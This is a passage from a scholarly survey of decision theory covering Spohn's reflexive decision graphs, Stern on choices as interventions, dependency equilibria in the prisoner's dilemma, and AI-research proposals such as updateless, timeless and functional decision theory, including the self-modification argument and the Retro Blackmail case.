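Spohn thinks that none of this affects Newcomb's problem or the toxin puzzle. Each has only one decision node and one action node, so deleting the decision leaves an ordinary model with a single act, and the ordinary rule is enough. This is correct as long as the agent sees no further decision ahead of her. His informal argument already needed this demanding view of deciding. His method doesn't help with Satan's Apple, because if Eve decides about each piece separately, there is no last decision to work back from. His graphs also allow only finitely many variables.

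### When is a choice an intervention?

Truncation treats an act as an intervention from outside the causal system. Meek and Glymour had traced the dispute between CDT and EDT to whether acts are such interventions, and Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, asks when a person can reasonably see her choice as one.

Stern thinks that whether a player should follow EDT depends on why the predictor succeeds. If he would be right in every possible game, not just those played so far, nothing could make her act against the prediction, so she can't think of her choice as coming from outside the system. She also can't think of it that way if he is right 95% of the time and his errors are pure chance or happen only when the air pressure fluctuates. Stern thinks she should follow EDT in all these cases. With the 95% predictor, the expected value under EDT is $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000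 for taking both.

She may also be unsure whether her choice is an intervention. Suppose ten players in a hundred have a special freedom that lets them escape their usual causes, and nobody knows who they are. A player should then be 10% confident that she is intervening. The obvious proposal is to average the two calculations, weighting the causal one at 10% and the evidential one at 90%. With the 95% predictor, a player who averages this way takes both boxes only if she is more than about 99.9% confident that she is intervening.

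Stern rejects the average because of cases like this one. Moriah wants yellowish skin for her zombie costume at Halloween. Iron deficiency makes people yellowish and tired. A weird obsession with Halloween leads children to colour their skin yellow and makes other children avoid them. Moriah knows that her choice has nothing to do with iron, but it might come from an obsession. If she averages, she will count tiredness against the costume, though she knows it is irrelevant. Stern's remedy is for Moriah to evaluate the *intention* to colour her skin, which may be a sign of an obsession but isn't a sign of iron deficiency. Moriah works out what to expect given this intention under each hypothesis about what causes what, then weights the results by her credences in the hypotheses.

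Stern mentions Spohn only as an exception among causal theorists, but their proposals are similar because both assess an act through the state of mind that produces it. They agree that the player should take one box in Spohn's graph of Newcomb's problem, but disagree about Eells's graph. In Eells's graph, the player's intention to take one box is evidence that the million is in the box, and by Stern's rule this counts in favour of one-boxing. Spohn counts only what a decision brings about, so his theory is more recognisably causal.

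In another paper, *The Chances of Choices*, Stern argues that the Markov condition doesn't always oblige an agent to regard her intervention as independent of things it can't affect. The problem arises when the condition is used to constrain credences rather than objective chances. Suppose you know that two causally unrelated events either both have a 90% chance of happening or both have a 10% chance, and you think these possibilities equally likely. You should be 50% confident in each event. If you learn that one has happened, you should become 82% confident in the other, because the higher chances are now more likely. The events are therefore correlated in your credences, although no arrow connects them in the causal graph. Spohn reads the graph off the agent's credences, so he would need to exclude such cases or include the uncertainty about chances as a further variable.

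### Can you predict what you are deciding?

Philosophers have discussed "no probabilities for acts" more than the reflexive model. Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, argues against the view that someone deliberating can't rationally have credences about what she will choose, and names Spohn among its defenders. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that much of this dispute is about words.

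The argument starts from Frank Ramsey's proposal, made in the 1920s, to measure a person's credences by the bets she would accept. This method fails for an act she is still deciding whether to perform. If you offer a player $10 on condition that she takes one box, you only make taking one box $10 more attractive. Whether she accepts shows what she prefers, not how likely she thought she was to take one box. On Ramsey's understanding of credence, then, she has no credences about her present options.

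Joyce, by contrast, insists that a deliberating agent has credences about what she will do and that they help explain her behaviour. But he regards them as a special kind of belief that makes itself true, and he doesn't use them to calculate what an act is worth. He also holds that a free agent may ignore the evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce calls "belief" what Ramsey would have called "intention", and that the two otherwise agree. They trace the agreement to the way people answer questions about themselves. If someone asks what you are going to do and you haven't decided, you think about what would be best rather than look for evidence about your habits.

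Liu and Price cite Spohn's 2012 paper only when discussing the argument about bets, but his reflexive model fits their diagnosis well. The full model contains beliefs about the agent's acts, as Joyce wants, and the reduced one omits them, as Ramsey would. Liu and Price's conclusion concerns evidence about what the player will do, so it doesn't settle the direction of the arrow, which concerns what her act is evidence *for*. Price, who defends EDT, and Joyce, who defends CDT, both accept that a free agent may set aside evidence about her own choice.

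### Cooperation between two players

Spohn developed these ideas because of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, Ann and Bob, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives Ann's payoff first and Bob's second.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which neither player could do better by changing only her own choice. If fully rational players know how many rounds they will play, they would defect every time, by the same backward reasoning that troubled Spohn in the repeated Newcomb game. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn calls this "an outright refutation of the underlying theory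 of rationality", and so returns to the single round.

He proposes a different kind of equilibrium, in which the players' choices may depend on each other. Let *p* give a probability for each combination of Ann's acts a₁, a₂, … and Bob's acts b₁, b₂, …, and let *u* be Ann's payoff. Then *p* is a *dependency equilibrium* if, for every act aᵢ that Ann performs with a probability above zero, and every alternative aⱼ,

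Σₖ *p*(bₖ | aᵢ) · *u*(aᵢ, bₖ) ≥ Σₖ *p*(bₖ | aⱼ) · *u*(aⱼ, bₖ)

and the same holds for Bob. In words, neither player ever does something that has a lower expected payoff, conditional on doing it, than something else she could do. In a Nash equilibrium, Ann keeps her expectations about Bob the same when she considers a different act. Here they may change with the act.

Suppose Ann and Bob both cooperate with probability 37.5%, both defect with probability 37.5%, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 12.5%. If Ann cooperates, there is a 75% chance that Bob does too, so her expected payoff is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If she defects, there is only a 25% chance that he cooperates, so her expected payoff is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. Neither act is better, and the same is true for Bob, so this is a dependency equilibrium. It belongs to a family of dependency equilibria in which each player's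 expected payoff ranges from 1 to 2.

At the top of the range, both players are certain to cooperate. Defecting then has probability zero, so the expected payoff conditional on defecting is undefined. Spohn therefore uses sequences of distributions in which every outcome has positive probability. A distribution counts as a dependency equilibrium if some such sequence converges to it and the conditional payoffs satisfy the inequality in the limit.

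For example, mutual defection might start with a probability of 1%, each mixed outcome with 0.01%, and mutual cooperation with the remaining 98.98%. If Ann cooperates, Bob almost certainly does too, and she expects very nearly 2. If she defects, the chance that he cooperates is 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, so she expects about 1.02. As the probability of mutual defection shrinks to zero, with the probability of each mixed outcome kept equal to the square of that probability, her expected payoff tends to 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so mutual cooperation qualifies.

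Whether the inequality holds depends on the choice of sequence. If Ann and Bob cooperated independently, each with a probability approaching 100%, Ann would expect nearly 3 from defecting, and the inequality would fail. In general, it holds in the limit as long as Ann, if she defected, would expect Bob to cooperate with a probability of at most 50%, and the same goes for Bob. Spohn requires only that some suitable sequence exists, so his proof that mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium shows that some expectations would support it, but not that Ann has any reason to hold them.

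Dependency equilibrium rules out some outcomes, such as Ann always cooperating while Bob always defects. Ann gets 0 there and would get at least 1 by defecting, whatever she then expected Bob to do. The concept also differs from the older *correlated equilibrium* of the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which a random device tells each player what to do and neither gains by disobeying. Aumann's players still treat each other's behaviour as fixed when they consider disobeying, so they always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. In the game of hawk and dove, two players get 6 each if both give way. If only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get nothing. Correlated equilibria that treat the players alike give them at most 5.25 each, whereas a dependency equilibrium can give them 6 each.

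In 1982, Spohn had the idea that Ann's choice might depend on Bob's and his on hers, but he dismissed it as nonsense because the causation seemed circular. He later came to think the reflexive model could make sense of it, because an arrow from one player's act to the other's might result from deleting a decision from the model, as it does in Newcomb's problem. Mutual cooperation could then be fully rational even in a single round.

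Rational cooperation needs more than a correlation between the players' choices. If they tend to choose alike because they had the same upbringing, the case has Eells's graph, with the upbringing as the unknown factor, and by Spohn's rule both should defect. Suppose instead that Bob can read Ann's decision in her face before he decides, and tends to match it. Her decision then has a side effect on his, which gives her a reason to cooperate. But his decision has no influence on hers, so he should defect, and if she knows that he is rational, she can't expect him to match her. For both to have a reason to cooperate, each player's decision would have to influence the other's, perhaps while they talk and watch each other making up their minds. Even then, mutual defection would remain a dependency equilibrium, as every Nash equilibrium is, and the players would need a further reason to expect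 the better equilibrium.

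## The self-modification arguments from AI research

Spohn's two players both have a reason to cooperate only if each one's decision influences the other's. AI researchers consider players whose choices match without such influence, because they are copies of one program. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, put two identical programs into the prisoner's dilemma that Ann and Bob faced. The programs will certainly choose alike, but neither choice causes the other, so under CDT each treats the other's choice as fixed. Both therefore defect and get 1 each.

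Suppose that the original program can rewrite its own decision procedure before anyone copies it. If it keeps CDT, it can expect to get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, the copy will have the new procedure too, and the original program can expect to get 2. Since the rewriting causes the better result, CDT recommends in this case that the program stop following CDT.

Few people could change themselves so thoroughly, but a program with access to its own code might do it easily. Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make highly capable AI systems safe. They wanted a precise account of what makes a decision the best available before anyone built a system whose mistakes could be catastrophic.

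### The steps of the argument

The argument has several versions, but its main steps are these:

1. An agent can rewrite its decision procedure at little cost.
2. It expects to meet others who will predict its behaviour from the new procedure and treat it accordingly.
3. In some of these encounters, agents who follow CDT do worse than agents who follow some other procedure.
4. Rewriting would therefore cause better results, so CDT recommends its own replacement.
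5. A theory that recommends its own replacement is a poor one to build into an AI system.
6. Such a theory is also a poor account of rational choice.

A causal theorist can accept the first four steps, which only describe what CDT recommends. Step 5 is a conclusion about engineering and needs a further reason, since a designer might be content to start with CDT and let the system improve itself. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on a forum where much of this work first appeared, says that self-modification is inherently risky. Soares and Fallenstein add that a system following CDT would decline some of the changes it needs.

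The argument becomes normative at step 6, which requires the additional premise that a correct theory of rational choice would endorse its own use. An engineer can reject CDT as a design without accepting this premise, and not everyone who makes the argument relies on it.

### Dai's question about source code

This line of work started with a proposal about design that didn't mention self-modification. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to an input containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output. Answering "run S" doesn't help, because the question is what S should be.

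Dai then asks what would follow if S returned one output instead of another. Every program that runs S on the same input would get that output, and so would any program that does an equivalent calculation in different code. Dai treats the physical world as one large program with S inside it. If a predictor has simulated S, the simulation's result is therefore one of the consequences of the choice, even if the simulation ran yesterday. S should return the output with the best expected consequences in this broad sense.

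Dai's algorithm also continues to consider possibilities that its observations have ruled out. His example is Counterfactual Mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced on the same forum five months earlier. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the AI for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the AI $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. In Dai's version, the AI starts with $100. If the predictor is never wrong, the AI's final balance is as follows.

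| What the AI does on heads | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuses | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying has the higher average payoff as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time. So Dai's algorithm pays, even given the information that the coin has landed heads and that it will get nothing in return. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing at that point, although both would recommend agreeing to pay before the toss.

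The proposal later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), a name that, according to Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai's post doesn't use. Dai soon corrected it so that the algorithm chooses a whole policy at once, where a policy is a function *f* from possible inputs to outputs. As McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the corrected version, the value of a policy is

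EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) · U(*E*)

The sum runs over the possible histories *E* of whatever the algorithm's utility depends on. M(*f*, *E*) is the probability it assigns to *E* given that it implements *f*, and U(*E*) is the utility of *E*. The algorithm finds the best policy without using its input, then returns the output that the policy assigns to that input.

This closely resembles Meacham's rule, with policies in place of comprehensive strategies, and it raises the same question about initial credences. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation that Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted online, his colleague Abram Demski says that a basic problem for UDT is how to specify which prior an agent should use and how much information it should ignore.

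A commenter on Dai's post suggested the simpler rule that the program should do what its creator would want. Suppose the creator had time to write a giant table listing the best output for every possible input. The program should then return the entry for the input it receives. This rule recommends paying in Counterfactual Mugging, because someone writing the program before the coin toss would expect a program that pays to make more money.

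But another case from the same discussion suggests that the best design may also depend on the designer's own decision theory. Two people each write a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma against the other's program, and neither program has access to the other's code. If the two people would defect themselves, they have the same reason to write programs that defect.

### When wanting a new procedure counts against the old one

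A few days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky summarised his timeless decision theory (TDT) in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. According to TDT, an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she is carrying out, and therefore its output wherever else it runs. Yudkowsky (2010) later set out the self-modification argument at length in *Timeless Decision Theory*.

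Yudkowsky calls a decision procedure *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. CDT is reflectively inconsistent about Newcomb's problem. If an agent who follows CDT can edit her procedure before the prediction is made, CDT favours adding an exception that tells her to take one box, because this has the same good effect as binding herself. An agent who valued following CDT more than any amount of money might refuse, but Yudkowsky regards this kind of consistency as trivial.

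EDT is reflectively inconsistent too, as he shows with a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. You are about to drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One gives you an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns you a million dollars. The other gives you an unconscious desire for vanilla and earns you nothing. You then choose one of the two flavours, and you get an extra $1,000 if you choose vanilla. In the past, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

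After you drink, chocolate is worth $900,000 under EDT and vanilla $101,000, so EDT recommends chocolate. But if you can commit before the sodas are assigned, your commitment is no evidence about which soda you will get. Vanilla is then worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, so EDT recommends committing to vanilla.

Yudkowsky doesn't think reflective inconsistency always shows that a procedure is irrational. Suppose a superintelligence lets a mother choose between box A, which contains $1,000, and box B, which contains $2,000. The superintelligence will kill her daughter unless she picks the box that comes first in the alphabet and picks it *for that reason*. It can read her thoughts, so taking box A to save her daughter won't work. An AI in her position could add a temporary exception to its code and choose alphabetically. The AI would be right to do this, but that doesn't make choosing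 alphabetically more rational than weighing the consequences.

Yudkowsky proposes a test of fairness to distinguish this case from Newcomb's problem. The superintelligence responds to how the parent reaches her decision, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to which decision the player makes. Someone who takes one box on alphabetical grounds therefore does as well in Newcomb's problem as someone who takes it after careful thought. (In Nozick's original version, the predictor also leaves the box empty if he expects the player to toss a coin, but Yudkowsky drops this.) Yudkowsky calls a problem *decision-determined* if its outcome depends on nothing about the agent except the decisions she makes or would make in it. If a procedure does badly on such a problem, he thinks prejudice against its followers can't be the reason.

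For causal theorists, the natural test is narrower and is limited to *action-determined* problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent has actually done. CDT always gives the best results on these problems, and its followers never want to replace it when they face only such problems. Newcomb's problem falls outside this class because the predictor responds to a choice the agent hasn't made yet.

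Yudkowsky argues that real life falls outside it too, and borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is stranded in a desert, and a selfish driver will rescue him only if she expects a reward when they reach town. If the rescue costs her $20 and the reward is $100, she has an ordinary reason to care whether he will pay, so she isn't rewarding irrationality. If he never does what will be worse for him, he won't pay once he is in town, and if his face gives this away, she leaves him in the desert. Yudkowsky thinks that even a slight tendency to reveal our future choices makes CDT miscalculate, although the error may be small.

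He nevertheless stops before step 6. He says he has shown that CDT's followers will wish for a different procedure, but not that CDT is irrational. He thinks one could confidently call one-boxing rational if an attractive general theory agreed with CDT on action-determined problems and gave the best results on decision-determined ones. His case against CDT as an account of rationality therefore depends on both the self-modification argument and finding such a theory.

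### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue that even if CDT recommends its own replacement, designers can't leave the problem to the system itself, because what CDT recommends depends on when the system gets the chance to change. In their prisoner's dilemma, a program gets a better result if it rewrites itself before it is copied. If its first chance comes after the copying, CDT recommends no change, because one copy's rewriting doesn't cause the other's. The program has the same goal at both times, but it treats different facts as fixed.

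Their main example is a blackmail case involving a rich AI system that trades on the stock market. A researcher, known for honesty and for predicting AI systems well, has written a virus that would cost the system and the researcher $150 million each. Once the researcher releases it, the system can deactivate it only by paying $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release it only if confident that the system will pay.

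If nobody has yet seen its code, a system following CDT can patch itself to refuse to pay. The researcher will read the patched code, expect a refusal and leave the virus unreleased. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the system's *original* code. The system then gets a chance to patch itself, and the researcher decides whether to release the virus without seeing the result. The researcher knows about this chance, so the prediction depends on whether a program with the original code would use it.

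The researcher's copy of the code is out of the system's reach. Under CDT, the system therefore treats the prediction as fixed and compares its options like this:

| | Researcher predicts a patch, so no virus | Researcher predicts no patch, so virus released |
|---|---|---|
| System adds the patch | Loses nothing | Refuses and loses $150 million |
| System declines the patch | Loses nothing | Pays and loses $100 million |

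If the researcher releases the virus, declining the patch saves the system $50 million. Otherwise declining makes no difference, so the system declines. The researcher can work this out from the original code and so releases the virus, and the system pays $100 million. If the system is certain that the researcher expects no patch, it would even pay someone $49 million *not* to install one, since it would then lose $149 million in total instead of $150 million.

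Soares and Fallenstein point out that the system would decline the patch even if it were warned before the researcher obtained the code, provided that the researcher was going to read the original version. The original code was fixed when the system came into existence, so nothing the system does later can affect what that code contains.

They would like a system to reason instead that the program in the researcher's prediction has the same code and faces the same question, so it will reach the same conclusion. If the system adds the patch, so will that program, and the researcher won't release the virus. A system that follows CDT can't reason this way, because its choice doesn't cause the other program's choice.

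Soares and Fallenstein conclude that self-modifying systems which approximate CDT would not arrive at a satisfactory decision procedure on their own. Such a system has an incentive to get better at what it is already trying to do, but no incentive to change how it works out what would happen if it acted differently. Designers must therefore get this reasoning right, as well as the system's preferences.

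This is a strong reason not to leave the problem to the system, but it supports step 5 in a different way from the original argument. Step 2 is false in Retro Blackmail because the researcher reads the old procedure, not the new one, so CDT doesn't recommend its own replacement here. The complaint is that it *should* recommend a change. A causal theorist will deny this for the same reason that she takes both boxes.

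A defender of CDT can agree that nobody should build a system that follows it. A designer who follows CDT and foresees the blackmail would write the original code to refuse to pay, because doing so would cause the researcher to leave the system alone. So the defender can still think that CDT gives the right advice, including to the designer.

Soares and Fallenstein take two ideas from UDT to deal with such cases. One is to choose a policy instead of a single act, but this isn't enough for Retro Blackmail if the system still treats the researcher's simulation as independent of its choice. The other is to suppose that the system's decision algorithm has a different output, and to change everything that logically depends on it. They credit Spohn with discovering this second idea independently, though in his graph of Newcomb's problem the player's decision *causes* the prediction.

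They illustrate the combination with a version of UDT that searches for mathematical proofs. It considers outcomes from best to worst and, for each policy, looks for a proof that adopting the policy would lead to that outcome. In Retro Blackmail, the best outcome is losing nothing. The search finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, because a system that pays will face blackmail. It finds a proof for refusing, because the simulated program would refuse too, so the procedure selects refusing.

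The method has a serious flaw. If one can prove that a program will never choose some policy, one can also trivially prove that "if it chooses this policy, the best outcome follows", since anything follows from a contradiction. So if a program always makes the same bad choice, the search may rank a policy the program will never choose as the best one. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that nobody had a satisfactory account of what would follow if an algorithm returned something it in fact doesn't.

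### Functional decision theory and advice that changes

Yudkowsky and Soares present functional decision theory (FDT) as a single rule for all these cases. Under FDT, an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. They compare her and an accurate predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both will give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say the two results *subjunctively depend* on the same function.

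FDT uses this kind of dependence where CDT uses causal dependence. When a player imagines taking one box instead of two, she also imagines a different prediction, because the predictor has in effect worked out what her decision function returns. A gene that causes both smoking and cancer doesn't compute a smoker's decision function, so when she imagines not smoking, she leaves her chance of cancer as it was. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing without recommending that people give up smoking to get evidence that they lack the gene. But it requires agents to reason about what would follow if a function had an output that it logically can't have, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory theory of such reasoning.

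FDT and UDT overlap, and their defenders don't always use the names the same way. In the exchange he posted, Bensinger describes FDT as an umbrella term for approaches like UDT, and says that both superseded TDT because TDT refuses to pay in Counterfactual Mugging. Demski says that FDT may or may not ignore the agent's observations as UDT does. Both agree that FDT's main idea is for an agent to think of herself as controlling every instance of her algorithm.

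With FDT available, Yudkowsky and Soares take step 6. Burgess and Joyce accept that CDT's advice changes once a problem is under way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. The right theory would then already recommend what a person would have bound herself to do, so she wouldn't need to foresee the problem or spend anything on binding herself.

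They support this with an argument about information. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, because she knows that seeing the money will lead her to take both boxes. They find it alarming that someone could expect to do worse by learning more, when she could ignore what she learned. An FDT agent doesn't need the blindfold, because she takes only one box even when she can see the million.

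Yudkowsky and Soares say that both arguments get their force from a third, the argument from riches, which says that followers of FDT get more of what they want. They would recommend binding oneself if it were necessary for doing well. They also ask whether a causal theorist would hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter, in case she adopted the theory her parent thinks correct and became poorer. Their objection to changing advice therefore rests on the argument from riches.

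### The causal theorist's reply

A causal theorist can answer that rewriting oneself is an act, and CDT judges it by its effects like any other. If a new procedure will cause predictors to treat an agent better, CDT is right to recommend adopting it. The agent is then being rewarded for having a certain procedure, as in the case of the alphabetical superintelligence, which doesn't mean that CDT's account of rational choice is mistaken. By Yudkowsky's own account, replacing a procedure to get such a reward needn't show that anything was wrong with the old one.

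Joyce gives a similar answer in a dialogue that Yudkowsky quotes. Rachel takes the extra thousand in Newcomb's problem and Irene leaves it. Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the type who leaves it. Rachel says she does, because she wishes she had had Irene's options, which, unlike hers, included a million. But she still thinks she was right to take the thousand, given the options she had.

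Yudkowsky replies that Rachel isn't wishing for particular genes or even a particular way of thinking. She only needs to be someone who takes one box, for whatever reason, and what she takes is up to her. He would say the same about the alphabetical case, where the reward depends on the agent's reasoning as well as her choice. This difference between the two cases makes the comparison with the alphabetical superintelligence less convincing. But Rachel can accept the difference and still point out that the predictor responded to what she was like before she chose, which her choice can't now affect.

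The two sides also disagree about what counts as making the same decision at different times. Someone who commits to one box before the prediction and someone who takes one box on the spot usually both receive a million. Yudkowsky concludes that a consistent theory should recommend one-boxing at both times, because the results are the same. To a causal theorist, the early decision causes the million, while the late one is only correlated with it and costs a thousand dollars. Yudkowsky concedes that his argument is a thinly disguised version of this basic dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers.

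Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, also traces the dispute to the standard for judging rationality. He thinks it is rational to take both transparent boxes, although people who irrationally take one usually end up richer. On his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. A causal theorist can agree with them about which pattern is best to have and which to build into a machine, and still judge each act by what it causes.

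*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, suggests that defenders of these views treat "cooperating with your past self" as a consideration from outside decision theory, which would make their recommendations seem less absurd. They could then accept part of the reply. CDT could be right about which act has the best effects, while a person might still have another reason to do something else. But that reason is easiest to understand when her past self made a plan, and many of the players in these cases never made one.

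## How the arguments differ, case by case

Yudkowsky and Soares list Meacham and Spohn among those who had similar ideas earlier, and all four can recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. But their reasons differ, and so does their advice when the details of the case change. They disagree about what the player should evaluate, which beliefs she should use, what has to connect her choice with the prediction, and whether she needs to have committed herself.

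| | What the player evaluates | Which beliefs she uses | What connects it with the prediction | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT without binding | An act | Her current beliefs | The act would have to cause the prediction | None |
| CDT with binding | An act, which may be an act of binding herself | Her beliefs when she binds herself | Binding herself causes the prediction | She must have the means in time |
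| Causal cohesive theory | A comprehensive strategy | Her initial credences or ur-priors | The strategy causes the prediction | Only imagined |
| Evidential cohesive theory | A comprehensive strategy | Her initial credences or ur-priors | The strategy is evidence of the prediction | Only imagined |
| Spohn's theory | A decision, including its side effects | Her beliefs when she decides | The decision causes the prediction | She must really have decided |
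| FDT | An output of her decision function | Her beliefs, without conditioning on what she observes in the problem | The predictor works out the same function | None |

The date of binding matters because the player judges everything from that date. Soares and Fallenstein work out what a program following CDT would become if it could rewrite itself completely. The new program would always do what causal reasoning favoured at the moment of rewriting, so it would still do badly in problems that had already begun. Cohesive decision theory always uses the initial standpoint.

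FDT's entry in the table differs from self-modification, though the two are easy to confuse. A program that rewrites itself chooses a new procedure, whereas an FDT agent keeps her procedure and chooses its output. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a variant in which she compares other procedures and imitates the best one, but they find that this doesn't help, because the predictor studies the procedure she actually uses. To evaluate another procedure, she would have to imagine the predictor making his forecast as if her own procedure behaved like that one, which is the same impossible supposition FDT already needs.

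### Separating the act from the rule behind it

MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs as a common language for most of these theories. For each of the usual nodes for the act, the prediction and the money, a mechanised graph adds a second node that determines how likely the first node's possible values are, given the first node's direct causes. The node added for the act is the player's *decision rule*, which determines what she does in response to anything she might observe.

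In the graph, one arrow runs from the player's rule to her act, and another runs from her rule to the node behind the prediction, because the predictor bases his forecasts on what she is like. The rule therefore explains why the prediction and the act usually match, and the graph needs no separate node for her "predisposition".

The transparent game has an extra arrow from the prediction to the act, because the player sees the result of the prediction before she chooses. If the prediction also depended on the act, the arrows would form a circle, which causal graphs don't allow. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having accurate predictions depend on the rule. In their version, the predictor has to foresee only what the player would do on seeing the million, so he can be right even about someone who would take both boxes if she saw the million and one box if it was missing.

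Let *D* be the act, *R* the rule and *O* what the player observes. The notation do(*D*) means setting the act from outside, as in truncation. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish six theories by what each holds fixed in calculating expected utility. The last column gives each theory's verdict on a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs.

| Theory | Calculates expected utility given | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Identical programs |
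|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | *D* and *O* | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | do(*D*) and *O* | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | do(*D*) and *O*, in a logical graph | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | *R* | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | do(*R*) | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | do(*R*), in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

A theory is *updateless* if it chooses a rule without conditioning on the player's observations. A *logical* graph shows what would change if a piece of code gave a different result wherever it ran. In a physical graph of the two identical programs, their shared source code causes both of their rules, so changing one program's rule leaves the other's unchanged. In a logical graph, changing the rule means changing what the shared code compiles into, so the other program's rule changes too. On this analysis,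 FDT combines updatelessness with a different notion of causation.

The analysis simplifies FDT slightly. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the agent chooses only the output for the observation she has made. She uses the observation to identify which output she is choosing, but doesn't treat it as a fixed fact when she compares the alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that they would prefer her to choose a whole policy, which is how MacDermott and colleagues treat the theory.

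In the transparent game, MacDermott and colleagues calculate that a follower of CDT or EDT who can't commit in advance wins about $11,000 on average. If she could commit to taking one box on seeing the million, she would win $990,010. They point out that she could win the same amount without committing if, on seeing the million, she acted as though she had committed.

To leave the thousand, she has to evaluate rules instead of single acts and also ignore what she sees. If she evaluates rules but still conditions on seeing the million, a rule of taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and a rule of taking one is worth $1,000,000, so she takes both. If she ignores what she sees but still evaluates single acts, as CDT does, taking both is again better by $1,000, because her act doesn't influence the prediction.

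Like Spohn's decision node, the decision rule causes the act and can influence the prediction by a route that doesn't pass through the act. But a decision node represents the player's beliefs, desires and intention at a particular time, whereas a rule also covers observations that she may never make. In a reflexive decision graph, an act's only direct cause is a decision, so the player can't respond to something she sees unless a later decision takes account of it.

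MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between Spohn's theory and updateful FDT. They suggest that one could get a graph for updateful FDT by reversing the arrow between rule and act, so that choosing the act settles the rule, which in turn settles the prediction. Spohn's special arrow also starts at the act, but he draws it only where the agent's decision influenced the other event. Two identical programs in separate rooms don't influence each other, and their shared code corresponds to the unknown factor in Eells's graph. Both should therefore defect by Spohn's method, but cooperate according to updateful FDT.

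### The verdicts

The next table applies each theory to six cases. In the transparent game, the player sees the million. In Retro Blackmail, the question for most of the theories is whether the system should install the patch that would make it refuse to pay. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the theory's definition. A dagger marks a verdict that depends on the interpretation of the theory or the case.

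| | CDT without binding | CDT with binding | Causal cohesive | Evidential cohesive | Spohn | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Both: her act can't affect the prediction | One, if she binds herself before the prediction | One if the predictor can detect her strategy, otherwise both† | One: the strategy is a sign of the million* | One, if her decision influences the prediction | One: the predictor works out her decision function |
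| Newcomb, prediction before birth | Both: her act can't affect the prediction | Both: she can't bind herself early enough | Both: her strategy can't affect the prediction* | One: the strategy is still a sign of the million* | Both: her decision comes too late* | One, if the predictor worked out her function† |
| Transparent Newcomb | Both: the million is already there | One, if she binds herself before the prediction | One if the predictor can detect her strategy, otherwise both† | One: the best strategy always takes one | One if she decided before the prediction, both if she decides after looking† | One: the predictor works out what she does on seeing the million |
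| Toxin | Don't drink: the payment is settled | Drink, if being bound counts as intending† | Drink, if her strategy helps cause the intention† | Drink: drinking is a sign of having intended to* | Drink: deciding tonight earns the money | Drink, if her intention depends on the same function† |
| Satan's Apple | Take every piece: each adds something | Bind herself to a large finite number | Stopping is permitted | Stopping is permitted | No verdict: there is no last decision* | Depends on the version of FDT† |
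| Retro Blackmail | Pay: refusing costs more | Decline the patch and pay | Decline it: the original code is fixed* | Install it: a sign that the simulated program does too* | Decline it, unless the original code already contains the decision† | Install it: the simulated program gives the same answer |

### When the agent comes too late to affect the prediction

The causal theories disagree most clearly with the others when the prediction was made before the player was born. In the ordinary game, updateless CDT recommends taking one box because MacDermott and colleagues' graph has a causal arrow from the player's rule to the prediction. A rule that didn't exist yet can't have caused the prediction, so if the predictor is still reliable, something earlier must have influenced both the prediction and her rule. The graph then resembles the physical graph for identical programs, and setting her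 rule from outside doesn't change the prediction. Causal cohesive theory therefore recommends taking both boxes, while the evidential version, which doesn't require the rule to influence the prediction, still recommends taking one.

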